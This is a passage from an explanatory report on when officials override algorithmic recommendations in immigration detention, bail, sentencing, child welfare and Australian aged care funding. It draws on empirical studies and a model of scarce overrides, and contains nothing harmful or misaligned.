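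The same effect is a drawback when only one answer requires a written reason. If writing a reason makes people drop their weaker decisions, IPIC's requirement reduces weak rejections but not weak acceptances. The agency also collects evidence only of the errors its staff noticed, because a wrong recommendation that a caseworker accepted leaves the same record as a correct one.

The Home Office's evaluation found an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. This could be a sign of rubber-stamping, as Privacy International argues, but it could also result from better recommendations. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, so the Home Office learned less from these explanations than it had hoped.

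An agency could ask caseworkers for a reason when they accept a recommendation as well as when they override it. At one minute each, the reasons would take an hour of the caseworker's day in the example above, and that hour would count as waste under a speed target. If the agency instead asked for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances, this would take about five minutes a day, and the agency would still learn what its staff accept and why.

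### Approval, pay and time

Requiring a second person's approval also makes an override harder, and the effect depends on which decisions need it. In the British tagging reviews, a quality check could send a case back if the caseworker had decided to remove an ankle tag, but apparently led only to a report with feedback if the caseworker had kept it on. Mistakes in the person's favour could therefore be corrected before they took effect, but a mistaken decision to keep the tag on stood until the next review or a challenge.

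Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, is testing the opposite arrangement. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in six states in January 2026 and planned to run it for six years. Technology companies use AI and other software to check whether requests for selected treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, meet Medicare's coverage rules. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any final decision to refuse a request, so a clinician who disagrees with a refusal proposed by the software can stop it.

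The extra signature protects patients, but the payment scheme rewards refusals. CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality. Suppose the share is 10% and a treatment costs $8,000. A refusal that stands earns the company $800, while an approval earns it nothing. If auditors catch one in ten wrong refusals and take back the $800, they must add a penalty of more than $7,200 to make wrong refusals lose money on average. A company that faces a smaller penalty has a financial reason to prefer clinicians who sign quickly. Doctors can resubmit a refused request and patients can appeal, but they then have to do the work of getting the refusal reversed.

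Officials also need time to form a doubt. The EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers enough time, but operating the software can use it up. The 2018 complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* describes officers asking each newly detained person dozens of questions to complete the risk assessment, which could take 30 minutes or more. Officers spent that time gathering facts for the tool, and only then saw its ready-made recommendation.

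An official who wants to depart from such an answer responsibly may have to do the legal analysis from the beginning. In Britain, a lawful decision to detain someone requires estimating how long removal will take and assessing the person's vulnerabilities and risk to the public. Privacy International found no guidance in the IPIC manuals on how to weigh these factors. The rejections it saw in case files concerned clear obstacles, such as a missing travel document. A caseworker can confirm such an obstacle in a minute, but a judgement that detention would be disproportionate takes much longer to reach and defend.

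### What managers measure

Managers often watch the override rate because software records it automatically. IPIC can produce reports on all accepted and rejected recommendations over a week, a month or six months. But a low rate is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the recommendations are good, that rejecting them is too much trouble, or that staff have automation bias, which experiments have studied directly.

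The American detention tool shows how an agency's attempt to lower the override rate can go wrong. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the tool's scoring rules through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. When ICE introduced the tool, it told supervisors that they could override recommendations to follow existing local policies on detention and bond. To reduce how often they did so, ICE later changed the scores for some offences and the boundaries between risk levels, which moved some people from a low danger rating to a moderate one.

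Agreement between staff and software can therefore rise because the agency has changed the software to match what staff already do. That would be an improvement if the supervisors had been right about the risk. But Evans and Koulish found that the supervisors' overrides could be based on local policy, which the tool was supposed to replace with a consistent measure of risk.

A better check would have a second official decide a random sample of cases, some where the first official accepted the recommendation and some where they rejected it, without seeing the recommendation or the first official's decision. The Home Office checks IPIC every year by sampling data from its features and rules. This can find a faulty rule, but the agency has to examine caseworkers' decisions to find out whether they accept too many recommendations.

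### When to use a scarce override

Officials who know they can override only so often also have to decide when to do it. Pokharel and colleagues model this as a budget of K overrides for T cases, which arrive one at a time. In each case the official sees how much an override would gain, then either uses one or saves it, and cannot go back to earlier cases. The budget can stand for an official quota, but also for the number of free housing places, staff time, or a supervisor's patience.

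Let V(τ, k) be the highest total welfare the official can expect with τ cases and k overrides left. Let μ be the average welfare from a case under the standing rule, p the chance that the rule is already best, and Δ the gain from an override when it is not. The model then has one central equation:

V(τ, k) = μ + p × V(τ − 1, k) + (1 − p) × E[max{V(τ − 1, k), Δ + V(τ − 1, k − 1)}]

The official always collects μ. With probability p, an override would gain nothing, so the official keeps all k overrides for the next case. Otherwise the official either saves the override or uses it to collect Δ and continues with one fewer, whichever is better. E is the average over all possible gains.

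The calculation starts from the end. With no cases left, V is zero. With no overrides left, it is τ × μ. With at least as many overrides as cases, the official can take every gain, so each remaining case is worth μ plus the average gain, counting the cases that offer none. Working back from these values gives the best rule, which is to override when

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of having one more override for the remaining cases, so the official should use an override now only if it gains at least that much.

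Suppose an official handles two cases in turn and can override only one. Half of all cases offer a gain from an override, spread evenly from 0 to 10. Saving the override for the second case gives a 50% chance of a gain that averages 5, which is worth 2.5 on average. The official should therefore override the first case only if the gain is at least 2.5.

Such a gain appears in the first case with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%, and averages 6.25. In the other 62.5% of cases the official keeps the override, which is then worth 2.5. The expected total is:

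0.375 × 6.25 + 0.625 × 2.5 ≈ 3.91

An official who overrides at the first chance averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. Being willing to wait raises that average by only about 4% here. An official who could see both cases in advance would average about 4.17.

The threshold depends on how many cases and overrides remain. With three cases and one override left, it rises to about 3.9, because there are two later chances to use the override well. With three cases and two overrides left, it drops to about 1.1. Procedure can also raise the threshold. If each override requires effort that the official values at 1 on the same scale, the threshold in the two-case example rises from 2.5 to about 3.0 in the first case and from 0 to 1 in the second. The official then corrects only the larger errors.

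Rare large gains make waiting more valuable. In each row of the next table, half of all cases offer a gain, and that gain averages 5. The threshold for the first case is therefore 2.5 in every row, but the official's behaviour differs greatly from row to row.

| Gain, when there is one | Chance of an override in the first case | Result with the threshold | Result of overriding at the first chance |
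|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 37.5% | 3.91 | 3.75 |
| 1 nine times in ten, otherwise 41 | 5% | 4.43 | 3.75 |

If every gain is 5, waiting cannot lead to a larger one. In the last row, an official who uses the only override on a gain of 1 may have none left when a case with a gain of 41 arrives. A housing placement that averts an immediate danger is an example of the larger gain.

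Pokharel and colleagues prove that if each household's improvement has the form a + sX, where X has a fixed distribution, neither the shift a nor the scale s affects how often the best official overrides. The shift cancels out because the gain is the difference between two households' improvements, and the scale multiplies the gain and the threshold equally. Stakes a thousand times higher would therefore leave the override rate unchanged, as long as the pattern of large and small gains stayed the same.

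In simulations with 20 cases and five overrides, officials saved most of their overrides for the final cases when very large gains were possible but rare. When gains were more uniform, officials used their overrides at a nearly constant rate. If one office overrides less than another, a manager therefore cannot conclude that it is more timid or has less at stake, because it may be waiting for a few exceptional cases.

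The model assumes that officials know exactly how much an override would gain, that gains in different cases are independent, and that the budget is fixed. In practice, officials often only suspect that an override would help. Pokharel and colleagues expect that the threshold would then apply to the estimated gain, but they have not proved that the override rate would still be independent of the stakes.

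### Overrides in St. Louis

The same paper compares the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no formula to follow, so the researchers reconstructed a standing rule by training a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict placements from 34 features of each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the prediction.

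An upgrade meant giving transitional housing to a household for which the tree predicted shelter, and rationing meant giving shelter to a household for which it predicted transitional housing. The researchers tested whether overrides changed after other households moved out and freed places. The table shows how the odds of each kind of override changed after a typical rise (one standard deviation) in the previous week's departures.

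| Rise in departures over the previous week | Odds of an upgrade | Odds of rationing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 more from emergency shelter | 16% lower | 16% higher |
| 4.4 more from transitional housing | 10% higher (weak evidence) | 19% lower |

Caseworkers moved households towards whichever service had just gained space. This fits the model, in which a free place makes an override easier and so lowers the threshold for making one. It would also fit almost any account in which scarcity affects decisions, and Pokharel and colleagues accept that it does not distinguish their model from the others.

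The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. They were 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year begins. The model predicts that staff will use overrides early in the week or budget year when gains are fairly uniform, but ordinary office routines could produce the same pattern. Households that wait over the weekend may also be in worse shape by Monday, so more of them may need something other than the usual placement.

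The records also omit how many overrides a caseworker could make and how much each household would have gained from the other placement, the two quantities on which the model depends. The data therefore cannot show whether caseworkers reserved their overrides for the right households, or whether the overrides helped. Some overrides may not have been deliberate departures from any rule, since the rule came from the researchers' tree. The main estimates changed little, however, when the researchers made the tree simpler or more complex.

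Pokharel and colleagues want allocation software to show caseworkers the value of waiting as well as which cases deserve attention. To do that, an agency would have to use the outcomes it can observe to estimate the gains from overrides. Those outcomes come mostly from cases where a caseworker thought an override worthwhile, so the agency would also have to correct for the smaller gains that caseworkers passed over.

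## What happens when officials are free to override

Most research on whether overrides help comes from American courts and child welfare. The answer also matters to the law, because the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing on the ground that judges keep their discretion. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts both rulings in a wider critique of such reasoning.

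### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a risk tool recommends that a judge detain a defendant until trial. If the judge releases her and she turns up in court and commits no crime, the override looks wise. If the judge detains her, nobody learns what she would have done if released. Court records contain outcomes only for the decision the judge took, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

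Judges do not detain people at random, and they may have noticed something that the score leaves out. If so, the people they detained were riskier than the people they released with the same score. An analyst who fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike would underestimate the detained group's risk.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 bail judges with the algorithm that advised them. Because no one can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they tried two extreme assumptions, that all of them would have behaved well and that all of them would have offended or missed court. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. An agency that only tallies the results of its officials' overrides can therefore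 learn almost nothing about whether those overrides were good.

The better studies all rely on an accident or random assignment to separate the official's choice from the facts of the case. Courts assign cases to judges by rota, experimenters show officials advice in some cases and hide it in others, and a computer fault at one child welfare service displayed wrong scores.

Even with complete data on outcomes, someone has to decide what counts as a better decision. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may know that young people reoffend more often, and still think that youth makes an offender less blameworthy. A researcher who counts only new crimes will record that sentence as a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools. The problem is less serious in bail hearings, where the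 law often tells judges to consider little besides the risk of misconduct.

### Bail judges who did worse than the score

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and on the risk of missing court, and it recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for new arrests. Judges could ignore its recommendations for any reason. They overrode 18% of them, and rejected advice to detain far more often than advice to release.

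The study counts a decision as better if it leads to less misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. A strict judge will have low misconduct simply because few people go free, so the comparison holds the number of releases constant:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people a judge released − misconduct rate if the judge had released the same number of people in order of their scores

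Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them then miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to 14 such cases, or 17.5%, the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. For a judge who follows the score's ranking, the effect is zero, however many people the judge chooses to release.

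The second rate depends on how the people the judge detained would have behaved if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. Because the rota gave the judges similar defendants, they could compare lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 10% of those released misbehave, while another releases 90% and 11% misbehave. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 12% for the whole low-scoring group. The estimate is reliable only if the trend continues as assumed, but the results were similar when the researchers extended it in other ways.

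On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as the others did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They were no more experienced, and their politics and demographics were much the same, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic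 factors such as race.

The weaker judges also seem to have misjudged which information predicts misconduct. They put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on the aggravating factors that a pretrial officer had noted in the file. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Misconduct did not change detectably as a result.

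Judges in this city usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so much of the useful information was already on paper. The city might therefore benefit from adding the pretrial officer's notes to the score. Reserving the override for the best judges would be harder, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

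Pressure from voters does not seem to produce better overrides either. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that just before a competitive election for their seat, judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

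### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of such advice in real cases, which took place at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, for every arrested person. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge the scores and a recommendation. Otherwise the judge decided without them. The judge chose between cash bail, which a person has to deposit to get out of jail, and a signature bond, a written promise to return to court.

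Among the 1,891 cases from the first year, the judge chose a signature bond in 74.8% of those without advice and 74.4% of those with it. Preliminary results suggested that the advice may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but it had very little overall effect.

The lottery also gets round part of the selection problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, treat cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can count those mistakes directly, but they obey a simple identity:

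mistaken cash bails = people who would have behaved on a signature bond − people who got a signature bond and did behave

Since the lottery made the two groups alike, the first number on the right should be about the same share of each group, so it cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other, leaving only the observable part. In the preliminary data, 494 of the 943 people in the group without advice (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) in the group with advice. The advice therefore prevented about 0.7 mistaken cash bails per 100 cases, a difference well within the range of chance. The opposite mistake, a signature bond for someone who went on to commit a crime, fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, also within that range. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy on any outcome.

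The researchers also asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool. No case in the trial was decided that way, so the lottery can only put limits on the answer. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, following the recommendations alone would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judge made, particularly requiring cash from people who would have behaved. In 2024 they tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it also did worse.

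Officials in Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city overrode the machine at almost the same rate, but their overrides improved decisions in Wisconsin and made them worse in the city. The Wisconsin figures below come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' published case counts.

| Setting | Judge departed from advice to release or use a signature bond | Judge departed from advice to detain or require cash |
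|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, judges saw the advice | 12% | 54% |
| Dane County, judge saw the advice | 11% | 48% |
| Dane County, judge did not see the advice | 15% | 57% |

The last row shows why the phrase "override rate" can mislead. A judge who never saw the recommendation disagreed with it in 30% of all cases, and one who did see it disagreed in 24.5%, so most of what looks like resistance to the machine would have happened without it.

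The two studies reached different results partly because they measured different things. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better, with the number of releases held fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which also depend on its cut-off. With that cut-off, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge without advice required it in 25%. An algorithm can rank people well and still give bad advice if its cut-off is too low. Whether the advice is good also depends on how serious one considers each kind of mistake. Imai and colleagues found the recommendations too severe unless one considers a new crime or a missed court date serious enough.

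### Judges with aims of their own

Virginia began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. Lawmakers wanted to divert many low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges still made the final decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. They also compared people whose scores fell just above or just below a cut-off.

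The scores did influence judges. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended diverting. They also treated people with high scores more harshly, which offset their leniency towards people with low scores, so total incarceration did not change. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

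Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Relative to older defendants, the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%. If judges had fully complied, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

Whether these overrides were harmful depends on what sentencing is for, which the data cannot settle. In the later, published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated strict adherence and found that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have risen slightly. That estimate assumes that detained people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the selection problem affects it too. A legislature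 that mainly wanted fewer people in prison has reason to complain about the judges, but a defender of the judges can answer that a just sentence depends on more than predicted crime.

For sex offenders, the guidelines let judges go above the usual sentencing range when scores were high and made no change when scores were low, yet average sentences fell. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. A low score may have given them a way to justify leniency.

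Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested that idea in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to risk levels when, in June 2011, a new policy began to recommend no money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, for whom the risk level would have given judges little new information. Albright's explanation is that judges share the blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation, but carry it alone if they overrode one. Measures of time or paperwork would not capture this deterrent to overriding.

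Kentucky's recommendations took no account of race, but the racial gap widened because of how judges departed from them. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise Albright's finding that judges overrode the lenient default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Albright's 2019 analysis traced the wider gap to two sources. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, so white defendants benefited more often, and individual judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

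Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and they also received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

### Hotline staff and a faulty score

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a mistake involving a risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and draws on hundreds of items in county records. If the predicted risk that a child will end up in care is high enough, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

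For some time the software fed the model wrong data, often by recording a zero where the family had a history, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 and compared them with what staff did.

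The researchers looked for two kinds of automation bias. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, and an error of commission is a wrong action because the system recommended it. Staff avoided many errors of omission. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, but around 30% of the rest. The visits supported their choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

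The evidence on errors of commission is weaker. Staff investigated 66% of all referrals marked mandatory, and 57% of those that a correct calculation would not have marked. They were thus more likely to override the mark when it was wrong, even though overriding it meant going to a supervisor. But they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. Outside the highest band of scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

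De-Arteaga and colleagues measured success mainly by agreement with the corrected score, which is only a prediction. The outcome of a visit is a more direct test, but it exists only for families whom staff chose to investigate. The staff could open the county records that the software had misread, so their success shows that people can catch a data fault when they can see the correct data. This is easier than finding the flaw in a sound model's prediction.

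The county's working arrangements let staff judge cases for themselves. They heard the caller, saw the records and had learned the job before the score existed. They saw no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded staff to stop looking at the original data. The researchers could not say whether workers hired after the score was introduced would have done as well.

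Later work examined race in the same service. Lee and colleagues report a finding by Cheng and colleagues that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the score left racial disparities roughly unchanged. The two results are compatible, since one compares staff with the algorithm acting alone and the other compares staff before and after they had it. The narrower gap under staff decisions is the opposite of the pattern in Kentucky, but it is not proof of better decisions about individual children. It could come from investigating more white families, fewer Black families, or both, and some of those changes could be mistakes.

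### Officials who defer and officials who ignore

The power to override cannot help if officials do not use it, or use it in the wrong cases. ICE officers, for instance, seldom overrode advice to detain. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova that Lee and colleagues cite, people who monitored an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

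A low override rate would be easy to spot, but a rate can look healthy even when the monitor is changing the wrong recommendations. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are badly wrong, and a monitor changes 20, including only one of the bad ones. The other 19 changes fall on recommendations that were sound or nearly so. An auditor who counts interventions would see an active supervisor, although nine of the ten serious errors got through.

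De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies of automation bias in which people deferred more when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when they were accountable to others. Much of that research concerns pilots, doctors and plant operators, who diagnose existing conditions. In studies of algorithm aversion, people more often forecast outcomes, such as which students will do well. Even a good algorithm sometimes forecasts wrongly, and people who see it do so tend to stop using it, although they are more tolerant of errors if they can adjust the forecasts themselves.

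Judges seem more likely to disregard a tool's advice, as forecasters do, than to rely on it too much, as pilots do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the courtroom studies that judges lean too heavily on risk scores, and the decline in Virginia suggests the opposite. Pennsylvania is an extreme case. In 2020 it introduced a sentencing tool that suggested when a judge should ask for a fuller report on an offender. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and several probation officers and sentencing officials. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The state's sentencing commission also found that it had not affected sentences.

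Pruss argues that fear of machines does not explain why judges made little use of the tool, since even those who favoured risk assessment disliked it. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed so much that the final version displayed little more than the words "Additional Information". Counties already had their own habits about when to order reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part in the study. They were probably more familiar with such tools than their colleagues, who may have used this one even less.

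The result of the largest recent experiment falls between deference to scores and neglect of them. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that showed admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two models of similar accuracy and, for each of 19,545 applications in 2022, randomly chose which model's score officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For those applicants, showing officers the higher score rather than the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

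Admissions officers thus seem to have kept the university's arbitrary choice of model from affecting applicants' chances. However, the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error includes an increase of about one percentage point, a quarter of that rate. The experiment also does not test whether the officers chose well, since a university has no agreed measure of a correct admission. And the score was only one item in a thick file, with no recommendation or default decision. Albright's results suggest that officials might have responded more to an explicit instruction.

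### When overrides help

An official with real insight can still make an accurate system's results worse, because there are few errors to correct and many right results that the official might change by mistake. If a new mistake does as much harm as a correction does good, overrides help on balance only when more than half of them are right. The table shows what happens to 100 decisions if an official overrides half of the wrong results and a tenth of the right ones.

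| Wrong results from the system | Corrected by the official | Right results spoiled | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 7 | +8 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | −4 |

In both rows, the official is five times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one. When the system is wrong in 10% of cases, the official would have to be more than nine times as likely to do so for overrides to correct more errors than they introduce. An agency that improves its model may therefore have to reconsider an override policy that used to work. Overrides are likely to help more soon after a launch, a change in the law or a data fault, when errors are common.

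An official's knowledge matters more than how often the official disagrees. The Allegheny staff could check the original records, and the best bail judges used facts that the score left out. Such facts are common. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find simple rules that described how each of 21 magistrates decided bail, using 22,361 decisions from Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the good rules. They read a sample of those files and traced every puzzling decision to a recording error, a charge in another county or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

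Students may also benefit when advisers know things the algorithm does not. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University. In that trial, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers plausibly used context from outside the algorithm to target about two thirds of their interventions.

But extra information does not make officials consistent with one another. The Harris County magistrates reached the same decision on similar cases about 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss, although each agreed with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If an agency lets such officials override freely, their decisions will reflect both their knowledge of the case and their private rules about age, and the agency may not be able to tell which of these led to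 a particular decision. It is better to settle disagreements that follow a fixed pattern, such as how lenient to be with young people, openly in the rule.

The law also has to say which aims an official may pursue. Overrides by a bail judge can fairly be judged by the misconduct that follows if misconduct is all the judge may consider. But if a sentencing judge may also weigh blame, some overrides of a tool that predicts only crime will reflect blame rather than a mistake by the judge or the tool. An agency should then compare how officials treat people of different races who have the same score and similar facts, because the total override rate would have looked much the same whether judges were sparing young defendants or being harsher to Black ones.

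Agencies can allow overrides in some kinds of cases and not others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Whether it was also better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how one weighs the harm of detaining people against the misconduct that detention prevents.

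## Australia's removal of the override in aged care assessments

Since 1 November 2025, aged care assessors in Australia have had no power to change the level of ongoing home support that software calculates for an older person. They can still send the person to short-term or residential care when the software recommends something else. The government removed the override for home support so that people with similar needs would receive similar funding, whoever assessed them. Within a year, the Senate had voted to restore it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had recommended a law to let officials replace clinically inappropriate results.

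### How the tool sets a funding level

Older Australians who want government-funded care at home apply to the Support at Home programme. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that the questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. Officials told a Senate hearing that the interview can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex, and that assessors conduct about 24% of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

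Some answers lead to further tests. The tool contains 11 clinically validated scales, including a mobility index and a depression scale, and the assessor uses those relevant to the person's circumstances. The assessor can also write notes in free-text boxes. These notes help with the support plan, which sets out the services a person might use, but are not an input to the algorithm.

Once the answers are complete, the assessor runs the algorithm. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), which contains emails and guidance released under freedom of information law, describes the algorithm's three layers. It considers what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and then "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others like it. The result is one of eight levels of ongoing Support at Home funding, a place in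 a separate entry-level programme, or a finding that the person is not eligible for either. Another algorithm sets the person's priority for Support at Home.

The compounding factors enter through regression equations, which multiply each factor by a weight estimated from earlier data and add up the results. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose Joan has 43 points after the first two layers, and level 5 starts at 50. The equation adds four points for memory problems and two for repeated falls:

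43 + 4 + 2 = 49

Joan gets level 4. If the assessor is worried about something no question covers, she can describe it in the notes, but Joan's score stays at 49.

Finally, an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to make the decision, signs it. Under the Aged Care Act 2024, the delegate must follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025, which the department interprets as not allowing a different level. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose a decision-maker serves if they cannot change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior department official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She described the human decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers describe the person accurately. Dutch student grants officers had a similar role in the early 1980s, but they could reject the computer's proposal.

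The IAT is a rules-based classifier, not a solver, because it never compares Joan with other applicants. The efficiency aims come from the government, which wants consistent awards and control over limited funds. The department also planned to estimate the programme's cost using data from the tool's trial. Such estimates are more reliable if the same answers always lead to the same level, because officials then only have to predict how people will answer.

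### How the override disappeared

In February 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing several home care programmes with a single programme, and two assessment schemes with a single scheme. The department had begun work on a prototype of the IAT in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people and could override its result.

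A larger trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments of real applicants over three months. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system, but Taylor Fry did not examine the model. The reviewers understood that the department would test the model substantially, and that the results would help determine how much responsibility a human kept for the final decision. They treated whether the system could perform well enough to remove that person as outside their scope. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it directly determine anyone's funding.

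The trial produced little data on some of the assessment tools. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, at most about 660 people for each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests, including one designed for Indigenous people, in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

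Officials told the hearing that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The department planned to start using the classification for existing programmes on 1 July 2024, the first day of that budget year. The government therefore made its decision before the planned start of routine use, during which assessors' disagreements with the algorithm could have shown where it went wrong.

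This also explains why the two sides disagree about whether the department tested the algorithm. The department cites the 22,000 assessments, but Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people and their families, reports evidence to a Senate committee that the algorithm was never trialled before it was introduced. The 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data to build a classification, which is different from testing how well the finished algorithm sets people's funding when nobody can correct it.

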